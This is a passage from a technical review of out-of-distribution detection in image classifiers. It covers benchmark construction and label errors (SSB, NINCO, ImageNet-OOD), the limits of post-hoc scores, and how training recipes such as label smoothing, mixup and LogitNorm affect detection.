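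SABRE also needs labeled examples of unfamiliar inputs, which post-hoc scores are supposed to do without. The calibration and test sets contain different images, but their unfamiliar images come from the same three tissue types, an overlap that OpenOOD's protocol forbids. The results therefore show that a few labels can reveal which detectors work on unfamiliar classes already seen in the new setting. A fourth tissue type could still reverse the scores of a detector that passed the check.

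## Tests on similar new classes and on altered images of known classes

A detector can score a new class too high because it resembles a known one, or score a known class too low because it appears in an unusual form. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (2023) reports both errors in the same detectors, which rejected images of the training classes when the images came from a different dataset but were poor at detecting classes absent from training.

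Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs gives an MSP of 0.95 to a clear photograph of a dog, 0.80 to a photograph of a fox, and 0.60 to a pencil drawing of a dog. No threshold can accept both dogs and reject the fox, because the fox scores higher than the drawing. Standard benchmarks include new classes like the fox but leave out altered images of known classes like the drawing, so they don't show whether a detector wrongly rejects those images.

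### How SSB-hard selects similar classes

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, built the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) to test whether a detector recognizes new classes and not just new styles of image. Its ImageNet part draws on a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes, which include the 1,000 standard training classes. The classes form a tree of concepts, in which "elephant" lies below "placental", "mammal", "vertebrate" and "animal". Vaze and colleagues used this tree to choose the new classes:

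1. For each pair of a new class and a training class, measure the length of the path between them in the tree.
2. For each new class, add up its distances to all 1,000 training classes.
3. Sort the new classes by this total, then take 1,000 close ones as the hard set and 1,000 distant ones as the easy set.

The total distance is an imperfect measure of how easily a classifier could confuse a new class with a known one. With three training classes, a new class at distances of 2, 12 and 12 has a total of 26, and one at distances of 7, 7 and 7 has a total of 21. The second counts as harder, although the first is much closer to one training class. SSB-hard therefore favors classes from crowded parts of the tree, where a training class similar enough to cause confusion is likely but not certain.

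With a ResNet-50, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 78.7% on the easy set and 72.8% on the hard one. The new classes' similarity to the known ones mattered much more than their number. When Vaze and colleagues sampled new classes at random, increasing the number from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

They also built tests within a single category, such as birds, where it is clearer what counts as a new class. They trained on 100 bird species and used labeled attributes, such as bill shape and breast color, to measure how similar the other species were to those 100. The maximum logit's AUROC was 88.3% for the least similar species and 79.3% for the rest.

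### Known objects in the unfamiliar test sets

Many SSB images contain objects from ImageNet's 1,000 known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of several popular test sets for such objects. They left unclear images out of the count.

| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
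| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping labels. For example, SSB treats "rainbow lorikeet" as a new class, although "lorikeet" is an ImageNet class. Other errors come from other objects in the picture, such as a plate beside a table knife. These errors also affect earlier tests of several scores, which used Places, Textures and Species, and may partly explain the maximum logit's poor results on Species.

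The errors can also penalize the better classifier. One photograph shows a flying fox, a new class, with oranges in the background. A ViT recognized the oranges with enough confidence to accept the image, which counted as a mistake. A ResNet-50 wrongly predicted a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so its rejection of the image counted as a success. On Species, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector appeared to miss contained a known object.

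Published results are hard to correct for these errors. If the mislabeled images scored like ordinary familiar ones, even an otherwise perfect detector could reach an AUROC of only 0.534 × 50% + 0.466 × 100% = 73% on SSB-easy. The maximum logit reached 78.7%, so the mislabeled images must tend to score lower than ordinary familiar images, probably because the known object is often small, partly hidden or in the background. The errors' effect on a result therefore depends on how well the network recognizes such objects.

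### NINCO and its results

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner test set called NINCO, for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It contains 5,879 images from 64 new classes. More than half of the classes are species of living things, and the others include foods, scenes and household objects.

They excluded any candidate class that fitted even one of the names ImageNet gives to a training class. They could not use the Sumatran orangutan, because ImageNet's orangutan class lists the general word "orangutan" as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species. They then looked at every image alongside a ViT's five most likely ImageNet classes, and removed the image if any object from a known class was even partly visible or if they could not decide.

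The table shows FPR95 averaged over the 64 classes, so each class counts equally. The ReAct column uses ReAct with the energy score. Some networks were first trained on ImageNet-21K and then on the standard 1,000 classes.

| Network | Pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | ReAct | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | yes | 51.9% | 37.8% | 36.9% | 38.5% | 27.5% |
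| ViT-B | no | 69.5% | 67.7% | 68.1% | 65.8% | 60.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | yes | 47.2% | 41.1% | 43.3% | 40.5% | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | no | 64.7% | 71.5% | 89.1% | 85.9% | 65.8% |
| ResNet-50 | no | 72.4% | 74.3% | 77.9% | 97.4% | 85.9% |

On networks that weren't pre-trained on extra data, the newer logit scores usually do worse than the MSP. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 12 such networks, and the maximum logit had a lower FPR95 than the MSP on only three of them, and the energy score on only one. On the nine networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the maximum logit always had a lower FPR95 than the MSP, but it had a higher AUROC on only five.

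ReAct had an FPR95 of 97.4% on ResNet-50, even though it slightly outperformed the MSP on near-OOD images in OpenOOD. The two tests used different ResNet-50 networks, with accuracies of 80.4% and 76.2%, so differences in training may explain the conflicting results.

Results for individual classes also varied widely around the averages. The pre-trained ViT with the Mahalanobis score was the best detector overall, but it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often confused with sea lions. It also accepted 91% of cat-faced spiders and 84% of donuts. Fur seals and sea lions are visually distinguishable, since a ViT trained to name ImageNet-21K classes identified 92% of the fur seal images correctly.

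Good results on similar classes also don't guarantee good results on simple images. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the detectors on plain black images, which a faulty camera might produce. With the pre-trained ConvNeXt-B, the Mahalanobis score classified all of them as in-distribution, while the MSP classified none of them that way.

### A cat-or-dog classifier shown a fox

The fur seal result suggests that a classifier can fail to use the necessary information even when the image contains it. Li, Lu and colleagues argue this more generally in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the extended version of a 2025 position paper. A classifier learns features that separate its known classes from one another, and its training does not require features that separate those classes from everything else.

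For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs might have two activations in its penultimate layer, one that responds to a long muzzle and one that responds to a flat face. A typical dog has activations (4, 0) and a typical cat (0, 4). The weights are (1, −1) for dog and (−1, 1) for cat, with no offsets.

| Input | Activations | Logits for dog and cat | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | (4, 0) | (4, −4) | 0.9997 |
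| Fox in profile | (4, 0) | (4, −4) | 0.9997 |
| Pug | (2.5, 2) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.73 |
| Fox facing the camera | (2.5, 2) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.73 |

The fox in profile has a long muzzle, so its activations match those of a typical dog. People might recognize it by its reddish fur, but both cats and dogs can have reddish fur, so the classifier may never have learned a feature for that color. Because their activations match, the fox and the dog also have the same maximum logit, energy score and distance to the average dog. Clipping or rescaling the activations cannot separate them either, because it changes both in the same way.

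The fox facing the camera has a low MSP, but so does the pug, a known dog with an unusually flat face. A low MSP means that the network splits its probability fairly evenly between "cat" and "dog". Li and colleagues call this label uncertainty and distinguish it from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to any known class. Label uncertainty is high for an ambiguous familiar image and low for an unfamiliar image that closely matches one class.

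If two inputs have identical activations, no score computed from those activations can separate them. How often this happens has to be measured. Research by Pearce and colleagues on why softmax confidence works gives reasons to expect that many unfamiliar inputs will produce activations different from those of familiar inputs, though training does not guarantee it.

### How much a better score could recover

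Li and colleagues first tested the argument on small networks. They trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. The network classified the known classes with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. A smaller network trained on automobiles and trucks labeled many dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it gave real trucks.

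On ImageNet, they tried to separate errors that a better score could fix from errors that no score could fix. For each of four networks, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones, then tested it on new images from the same two groups. They called this classifier an oracle because a real detector would not have the unfamiliar examples. They treated the difference between its AUROC and 100% as irreducible error.

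In their study of logit distributions, Liang and colleagues took some of the unfamiliar images from ImageNet-OOD, which holds 31,807 hand-selected images from 637 new classes. On difficult sets like this one, even the oracle could not cleanly separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

"Irreducible" is too strong for this estimate. The oracle can only divide the features with a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate them better. It also uses only features from the last layer, although earlier layers can preserve differences that later layers lose. The result is good evidence that the unfamiliar images are hard to separate using these features, but it does not set a limit for every possible score.

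In a second experiment, Li and colleagues looked at information that the features contain but the Mahalanobis score uses poorly. They reduced the features to between 32 and 256 combinations, choosing the number that gave the best AUROC for each unfamiliar dataset. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average and, for the two transformers, removed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

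A deployed detector could not choose these combinations without unfamiliar examples, and the choice did not transfer between datasets. With the smaller transformer, the 32 combinations that best detected ImageNet-OOD images made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. This fits the earlier point that the ideal score depends on the distribution of the unfamiliar inputs. It also means that much of the error in these tests comes from not knowing which combinations to use, rather than from features that have lost the relevant information.

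Two more ImageNet tests examined label uncertainty. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class, so it is reasonable for a classifier's predictions on them to be uncertain. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the familiar images, the AUROC of the logit-based scores against ImageNet-OOD fell to about 60%.

For the opposite problem, they used the "striped" images from Textures, on which the logit-based scores did about as well as chance. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the stripes often belong to a zebra, which is an ImageNet class, so some of the confident predictions may be correct. This weakens the evidence, and repeating the test without the zebras would show how much of the failure remains.

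### Larger models, combined scores and a reply

If missing features cause the problem, a larger network trained on more varied data should help. Vaze and colleagues found some support for this on SSB-hard, where a network's accuracy on known classes correlated with its AUROC at 0.88 across several designs and close to 1 within the ResNet family.

Li and colleagues agree that scale helps but argue that it doesn't solve the problem. They tested 12 networks, up to a very large transformer (ViT-G/14) trained with the DINOv2 method on internet-scale data. Results improved slowly with size. Even for ViT-G/14, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and the best detector did clearly worse than the oracle.

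Pre-training can also make a test easier than it appears. ImageNet-OOD's images come from ImageNet-21K, so pre-training on ImageNet-21K exposes a network to the supposedly new classes before the test. Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose sharply for such networks, while accuracy changed little. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pre-training helped about as much on new classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K as on those that don't. Exposure to the new classes is therefore a plausible cause of the rise on ImageNet-OOD, but it can't explain every benefit of pre-training.

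Another possible remedy is to combine different scores. Li and colleagues put the MSP and the Mahalanobis score on a common scale and added them. This helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, an existing method that combines features with logits, did not consistently beat simpler methods.

These results don't rule out useful combinations. With one transformer, CORE did better on NINCO than the energy score alone. This is compatible with the argument, because the features may contain information that the energy score ignores. But CORE will also fail if the fox and the dog have identical features.

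The most direct remedy is to add a class for "anything else" and train it on examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The network assigned new images of bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class, but it did not do this well for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Similarly, to recognize that foxes are neither cats nor dogs, a cat-or-dog classifier would need examples of foxes or similar animals in its extra class.

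*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to the argument without trying to refute it. On another set of tests, it reports a similar gap between an oracle and detectors that have no unfamiliar examples. It also describes a benchmark whose unfamiliar images mistakenly included one of the training classes. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. A very low AUROC can therefore come from a fault in the test, and researchers should check for this before concluding that a classifier lacks the necessary features.

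### Known classes in altered form

OpenOOD tests for the opposite failure in what it calls full-spectrum detection. The unfamiliar images stay the same as in its standard tests, but the familiar test set also includes altered images of known classes. For the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues added images from three sources:

- ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs, for example with blur or noise. They sampled 10,000 images evenly across 15 kinds of corruption and five levels of severity.
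- ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of the classes.
- ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs of all 1,000 classes.

A detector must score all of these images above the unfamiliar ones to get a perfect AUROC.

The fall of more than ten points for most detectors on near-OOD data understates how badly the altered images do, because almost half of the familiar images are still the original ones. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images and ImageNet-V2 has 10,000, so the test contains 50,000 added images and 45,000 originals. Take a detector with an AUROC of 76% on the standard near-OOD test, which is what the MSP reaches. If its AUROC fell by ten points to 66%, the AUROC for the added images alone would have to satisfy

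(45,000 × 76% + 50,000 × A) / 95,000 = 66%

This gives A = 57%. A ten-point fall overall would therefore mean a 19-point fall for the added images, and the detector would be only slightly better than chance at ranking them above new classes.

Drawings are probably among the hardest altered images for these scores. In experiments by Wang, Vaze and Han, the maximum logit separated ordinary photographs from renditions of known classes, such as drawings, better than from a hard set of new classes. The renditions therefore appear to score lower than many new classes, just as the drawing of a dog scored below the fox.

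Zhang and colleagues found that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, often improved detection in both the standard and full-spectrum tests. They suggest that augmentation makes a network rely more on features tied to an image's meaning and less on incidental patterns.

Outlier exposure, another common training method, teaches a network to be uncertain about a large collection of unfamiliar images. When Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 network, it improved detection on most sets of new classes but lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. Under most benchmarks, the network should accept these altered images.

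Adversarial attacks deliberately alter known images, and the aim in these tests is to reject the altered images. *TriScore* combines the energy score with two measures of how easily a prediction changes. It reports the best mean AUROC in a comparison with 15 post-hoc methods on four ImageNet networks. However, the attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detector.

### When only the class changes

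A full-spectrum test measures both failures together, so it can't show which one a new score reduces. ImageNet-OOD isolates the detection of new classes by taking its images from the larger ImageNet collection, which should keep differences in style and image source small. Li and colleagues cite it to support their view that the MSP remains highly competitive with newer methods.

Their own measurements allow a direct comparison with the maximum logit. The table shows FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD and on Textures, whose images differ from ImageNet's in both appearance and class.

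| Network | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | 79.7% | 80.3% | 67.2% | 57.9% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

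On Textures, the maximum logit lowers every network's FPR95 by 8 to 14 points. On ImageNet-OOD, it is slightly worse than the MSP for four of the six networks and practically equal for a fifth. For most of these networks, its large advantage on Textures is therefore weak evidence that it can recognize a new class when the image style stays the same.

The exception is the largest network, where the maximum logit is 11 points better than the MSP on ImageNet-OOD, so the MSP can do clearly worse even when only the class changes. This network also differs from the others in its training method and data, so the comparison can't show whether size is the reason. Even with the maximum logit, the network accepts almost 45% of new-class images at a threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images.

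## Fifty-six versions of one network: how training changes the scores

In most comparisons, the networks differ in design, size, training data and training method, so it is unclear which difference changed the scores. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, isolated the training method. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes but by different methods, none of which was intended to improve detection. They then ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each network.

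The eight unfamiliar test sets fall into four groups: OpenOOD's near-OOD sets for ImageNet, its far-OOD sets for ImageNet, an "extreme" group made up of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and synthetic images that imitate problems such as a failed sensor. Krumpl and colleagues retuned the detectors' settings for each network, using separate validation images that included unfamiliar ones, so a detector's poor result on one network can't be due to settings left over from another.

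### Detection rises with accuracy, then falls

The table shows nine of the 56 networks. The AUROC is an average over all detectors and test sets.

| Training recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, strongest | 54.6% | 70.6% |
| Adversarial training, moderate | 70.5% | 86.0% |
| Plain recipe (the baseline) | 76.2% | 89.1% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
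| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| timm A2 | 79.9% | 86.7% |
| timm A1h | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% |

(timm and TorchVision are public software libraries that supply trained networks. The last three rows are recipes that combine many techniques to raise accuracy.)

Most of the networks at the low end come from adversarial training, which alters each training image to mislead the network and trains the network to classify it correctly anyway. Stronger alterations lower accuracy more, and detection worsens as accuracy falls. Among networks more accurate than the baseline, detection instead worsens as accuracy rises, and the most accurate network has the second-lowest AUROC.

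Krumpl and colleagues report a rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC of 0.38 up to the baseline and −0.08 from there on. The second figure is close to zero, but both appear to pool results from individual detectors and test sets, which vary widely. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* lists each network's average AUROC. With these averages, the correlation is about 0.76 for the 30 networks up to the baseline and −0.58 for the 27 from the baseline upwards, so the fall is substantial.

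When detection gets worse, the cause is probably the training recipe rather than accuracy itself. The mixup and AugMix networks are equally accurate, but their AUROCs differ by more than five points. Two timm recipes, A1 and A1h, both reach about 80.1% accuracy, with AUROCs of 84.7% and 75.7%.

### The pairing of network and detector

Krumpl and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in AUROC comes from the network, how much from the detector, and how much from their combination. Suppose detector P scores 95% on one network and 75% on another, while detector Q scores 75% on the first and 95% on the second. Both detectors average 85%, and so do both networks, so all of the variation comes from the combination.

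The real data lie partway towards this extreme. The group of test images explains 34% of the variance in AUROC, the pairing of network and detector 21%, the network alone 10%, and the detector alone 7%. Excluding the near-OOD sets, on which every detector performs poorly, raises the pairing's share to about a third.

No detector was best in every case. SCALE, which rescales activations by how evenly they are spread, had the best average rank at 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22). Ranks run from 1 (best) to 21 (worst), and a random order would average 11. GRAM, a 2020 method that compares statistics of the activations in many layters with those of the training data, averaged 6.54. The MSP, temperature scaling and KL matching ranked worse.

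SCALE, ASH, ReAct, DICE and a gradient-based score called GradNorm all achieved their highest results, or close to them, on the plain recipe. Krumpl and colleagues suspect this is because researchers developed and tested these methods on plainly trained networks. GRAM lost only 1.7 points on average when the recipe changed, and fDBD, which uses the distance to the boundaries between classes, lost 2.2. SCALE's average rank is therefore a weak reason to choose it for a network trained another way.

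### Correct and misclassified familiar images

Accuracy could affect detection through the familiar images that the network misclassifies. Krumpl and colleagues split the familiar test images into correctly classified and misclassified ones and compared each group with the unfamiliar images. KNN is the score based on the nearest training activations. The figures are averages over networks and groups of test sets.

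| Detector | Correct against unfamiliar | Misclassified against unfamiliar | Correct against misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

The MSP separates correct answers from unfamiliar images slightly better than the other two do. It does much worse than they do on misclassified images because it tends to give those low scores too. GRAM can't separate correct answers from wrong ones, which helps in this task because a misclassified dog is still a familiar input.

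The overall AUROC is an average of the first two columns, weighted by accuracy. If a is the share of familiar images that the network classifies correctly,

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) · AUROC(misclassified)

Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% moves a tenth of the familiar images from the second group to the first. If nothing else changed, the MSP would gain 0.1 × (90.72 − 67.70) = 2.3 points, KNN would gain 0.5 and GRAM would gain nothing. A more accurate network therefore raises the MSP's score slightly, even if it has learned nothing new about unfamiliar images.

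### The case that accuracy helps

In the paper that introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark, Vaze and colleagues argued that a good classifier may be enough for detection. On small image collections, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. Some of that correlation comes from combining easy and hard collections, since a network trained on digits will do better at both classification and detection than one trained on varied photographs.

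A second experiment avoids that problem by taking all its classes from one collection. Vaze and colleagues trained a small network on 20 Tiny ImageNet classes, used the other 180 as new classes, and improved the training step by step. Each row below keeps most of the improvements from the rows above it. The score is the maximum logit.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data | 64.3% | 69.6% |
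| 200 passes, smoother learning schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger image augmentation | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 passes | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Gradual start to training | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |

Accuracy rose by 20 points and AUROC by 13. The change in the mix of correct and misclassified images can't explain the whole rise in AUROC. Even if the gap between the two groups were as wide as the MSP's 23 points, the change would add less than five points. The network must also have become better at separating the new classes from the images it classified correctly.

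Vaze and colleagues offer an explanation based on activation length. Once the network classifies an image correctly, training can lower the loss further by lengthening the activations, which widens the gaps between logits. For a difficult image, longer activations would increase the loss from a wrong answer, so training keeps them short. New classes apparently behave like difficult images. In a CIFAR-10 network, activations for known and new classes started at similar lengths, but those for the known classes grew much more.

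They also argue from calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. A network trained on unlimited data with the usual loss would be perfectly calibrated, so they expect more accurate networks to be better calibrated and therefore better at detection. Krumpl and colleagues found little support for the link between calibration and detection. The rank correlation between calibration error and AUROC was only −0.17 overall, and it came almost entirely from the adversarially trained networks.

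The two studies are compatible because they improve accuracy in different ways. In the Tiny ImageNet experiment, the first network was undertrained, and much of the gain came from training it longer. The near-perfect correlation within the ResNet family on SSB-hard came from networks of different depths. Krumpl and colleagues fixed the depth and started from a well-trained baseline, so further accuracy had to come from techniques that change what the network learns to output. Their results below the baseline agree with those of Vaze and colleagues, who also noted that the trend seemed less clear at very high accuracy.

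The studies also used different detectors. Vaze and colleagues used the MSP, the maximum logit and one trained method. Among the 21 detectors, the fall in detection above the baseline was pronounced for SCALE and ReAct, negligible for GEN and GRAM, and absent for KL matching. Choosing a ResNet-50 only for its higher accuracy could therefore make detection much worse, depending on the score.

### Label smoothing

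Label smoothing takes a little probability away from the correct class in each training label and spreads it over all K classes. With strength α, the target for class i becomes

t_i = (1 − α) · [1 if i is the correct class, otherwise 0] + α/K

With label smoothing at α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the correct class has a target of 0.9001 and every other class 0.0001. The loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1. With ordinary labels, a larger lead always lowers the loss. Smoothing draws the training images towards the same lead, which narrows the spread of their top logits.

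A narrower spread is harmless in itself, since halving every logit would leave the ranking by maximum logit unchanged. The harm comes from uneven narrowing. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, compared the gradients of the two losses. For a prediction whose probability of being wrong is P, smoothing adds a downward push on the top logit of

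α(1 − P) − α/K

With the same α and K, a prediction that is 90% likely to be correct gets a push of 0.0899, and one that is 30% likely to be correct gets 0.0299. Smoothing therefore suppresses the prediction that is more likely to be correct about three times as strongly. If the network fitted the smoothed targets perfectly, its confidences would stay in the same order, but networks fit some kinds of image much better than others.

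Xia and colleagues tested this in selective classification, where a network answers only the inputs it is most confident about. They trained ResNet-50 networks that differed only in α and combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes. The table covers the most confident tenth of all predictions, ranked by MSP.

| Smoothing, α | Sketches accepted | Wrong answers, photographs | Wrong answers, sketches | Error rate |
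|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

Smoothing gives the network more confident errors, especially on sketches, which it had not trained on. Every sketch shows a known class, so this is strong evidence about errors but only indirect evidence about new classes. If poorly fitted images escape suppression, new classes might too. But AUROC rose by almost five points when Vaze and colleagues added smoothing on Tiny ImageNet. On their other small datasets, however, the smoothing strength with the best validation accuracy was zero.

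In the networks trained with smoothing, wrong predictions also had higher top logits than right predictions with the same MSP. A score that restores the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes, could therefore rank errors too high. Xia and colleagues repaired much of the damage after training by dividing the logits by a measure of their overall size, which lowers the score of a prediction with a high top logit for its MSP. This adjustment hardly helped networks trained without smoothing, whose top logits were similar for right and wrong predictions.

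### Mixup and CutMix

Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, also softens the labels. A blend of 60% dog and 40% cat has the target (0.6, 0.4), so the loss is lowest when the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by log(0.6/0.4), which is only 0.41. CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another and splits the label in proportion to area. Both train the network to give moderate logits to images that show only part of the evidence for a class.

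Krumpl and colleagues examined how this affected the activations and two scores, using iNaturalist as the unfamiliar data. The activation lengths are relative to the TorchVision 2 recipe, which combines both techniques with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and weight averaging.

| Training recipe | Average activation length | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.91 | 30.6% | 16.8% |
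| Mixup | 2.22 | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 1.40 | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 1.00 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

(The tests ran on OpenOOD's code, which counts unfamiliar images as positives, so FPR95 here is probably the share of familiar images rejected.)

With each recipe, the range of top logits narrowed and the logits of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more. The FPR95 rises because of the overlap, not the narrower range. ReAct worsens the most because it relies on unfamiliar images producing unusually large activations, and that pattern changed with the recipe. Its FPR95 is half that of the maximum logit on the plain network, but higher than the maximum logit's with TorchVision 2.

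This probably explains why ReAct failed on NINCO after doing fairly well in OpenOOD. The NINCO test used a more accurate ResNet-50, whose 80.4% accuracy is typical of the newer training recipes.

The comparison can't separate the effects of the individual parts of TorchVision 2. Krumpl and colleagues also tested just one network per recipe, without repeating the training. How a technique is used in training matters too. RegMixup, which adds mixup as an extra regularizer, had an average AUROC of 88.1%, one point below the plain recipe and four points above ordinary mixup.

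### Fixing the length of the logits

LogitNorm is a training method that acts on length directly. It divides the logits z by their length before computing the usual loss:

loss = −log softmax_y(z / (τ‖z‖))

Here y is the correct class and τ is a fixed temperature. With the ordinary loss, a network could double the logits of dog A from (10, 6, 2) to (20, 12, 4) and reduce the loss from 0.018 to 0.0003 without learning anything new about dogs. With LogitNorm, doubling the logits doesn't change the loss, so the network can reduce it only by changing the proportions of the logits.

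In the OpenOOD v1.5 tests by Zhang and colleagues, LogitNorm reached a near-OOD AUROC of 92.33% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.03% for the MSP on an ordinarily trained network. On ImageNet-1K it reached 74.62%, below the 76.02% for the MSP with ordinary training. The two tests differ in the number of classes, the images and the network, so they don't show why the advantage disappeared.

The CIFAR-10 result is hard to reconcile with the activation-length explanation, because LogitNorm removes the incentive to lengthen activations and detection still improves. Activation length may help detection in ordinary training without being necessary for it, or normalization may allow length to reflect how familiar an input is, as Haas, Yolland and Rabus reported.

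### Altered images and wrong labels

AugMix blends several altered versions of a training image and trains the network to give consistent predictions for them. Unlike mixup, it blends versions of the same image, so it doesn't blend labels. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 78.17% to 82.16%. In the study by Krumpl and colleagues, the AugMix network had the highest average AUROC of all 56. It beat the plain recipe by only 0.6 points, but it also improved accuracy by 1.4 points.

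Other forms of augmentation gave mixed results, so adding more augmentation does not reliably improve detection. AutoAugment, which searches for good combinations of image changes, had an AUROC of 89.5%, slightly above the baseline. PixMix, which blends photographs with patterned pictures, raised accuracy to 78.2% in its longer version but lowered AUROC to 87.3%.

Wrong training labels make detection worse. In *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024), Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund compared detectors on networks trained with different amounts of label noise, and detection declined along with accuracy. Label noise is closely related to label smoothing, because replacing each label with a random class with probability α produces, on average, exactly the smoothed target given above. But each wrong label stays fixed, so the network can memorize it and become confident about a mistake.

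Krumpl and colleagues point out that networks trained on noisy labels mostly have baseline accuracy or lower, and in that range their own results also show detection rising with accuracy. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues traced their correlation almost entirely to correctly classified images. Krumpl and colleagues found only weak correlations for both correct and misclassified images, which makes sense if their wider range of recipes includes both accuracies where detection rises and accuracies where it falls. They also cite negative correlations in large-scale tests of a different approach, training with auxiliary outliers.

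### Neural collapse as an explanation

All of these recipes change the arrangement of the activations. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, first released in November 2025, tried to predict from this arrangement which detector will work. They use neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training and has four parts:

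1. The activations of each class shrink towards the class average.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and evenly spread, like the ideal weights that Pearce and colleagues derived.
3. The weights of each class line up with its average.
4. The network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest average.

If the class averages for Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes are spread evenly, they are about 90 degrees apart. A familiar image close to its class average has a cosine of nearly 1 with that average, while an unfamiliar image halfway between two class averages has a cosine of only about 0.7 with either. A score based on the nearest average should therefore detect the unfamiliar image easily.

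Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared VGG-13 convolutional networks trained from scratch with pre-trained vision transformers that they fine-tuned. They tested both on CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They grouped the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training data in CLIP's features. They compared unfamiliar images only with correctly classified familiar ones, and looked for detectors that were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

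| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified images | MSP, GEN | MSP, GEN and similar scores |
| Near unfamiliar images | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Middle and far unfamiliar images | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

(NNGuide combines the energy score with similarity to training images, CTM compares activations with typical ones for each class, and kernel PCA measures how badly a model of the familiar activations reconstructs a new one.)

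VGG-13 came close to neural collapse on Tiny ImageNet, where CTM and NNGuide did best. On CIFAR-100, its weights matched the class averages less well, and fDBD was also among the best scores, perhaps because distance to a boundary is more informative when the averages don't determine the boundaries. On CIFAR-10, the class averages were well separated, so familiar images had one clearly dominant logit, which suits the energy score and the maximum logit. The transformer collapsed less on every dataset, and scores based on class averages lost their advantage.

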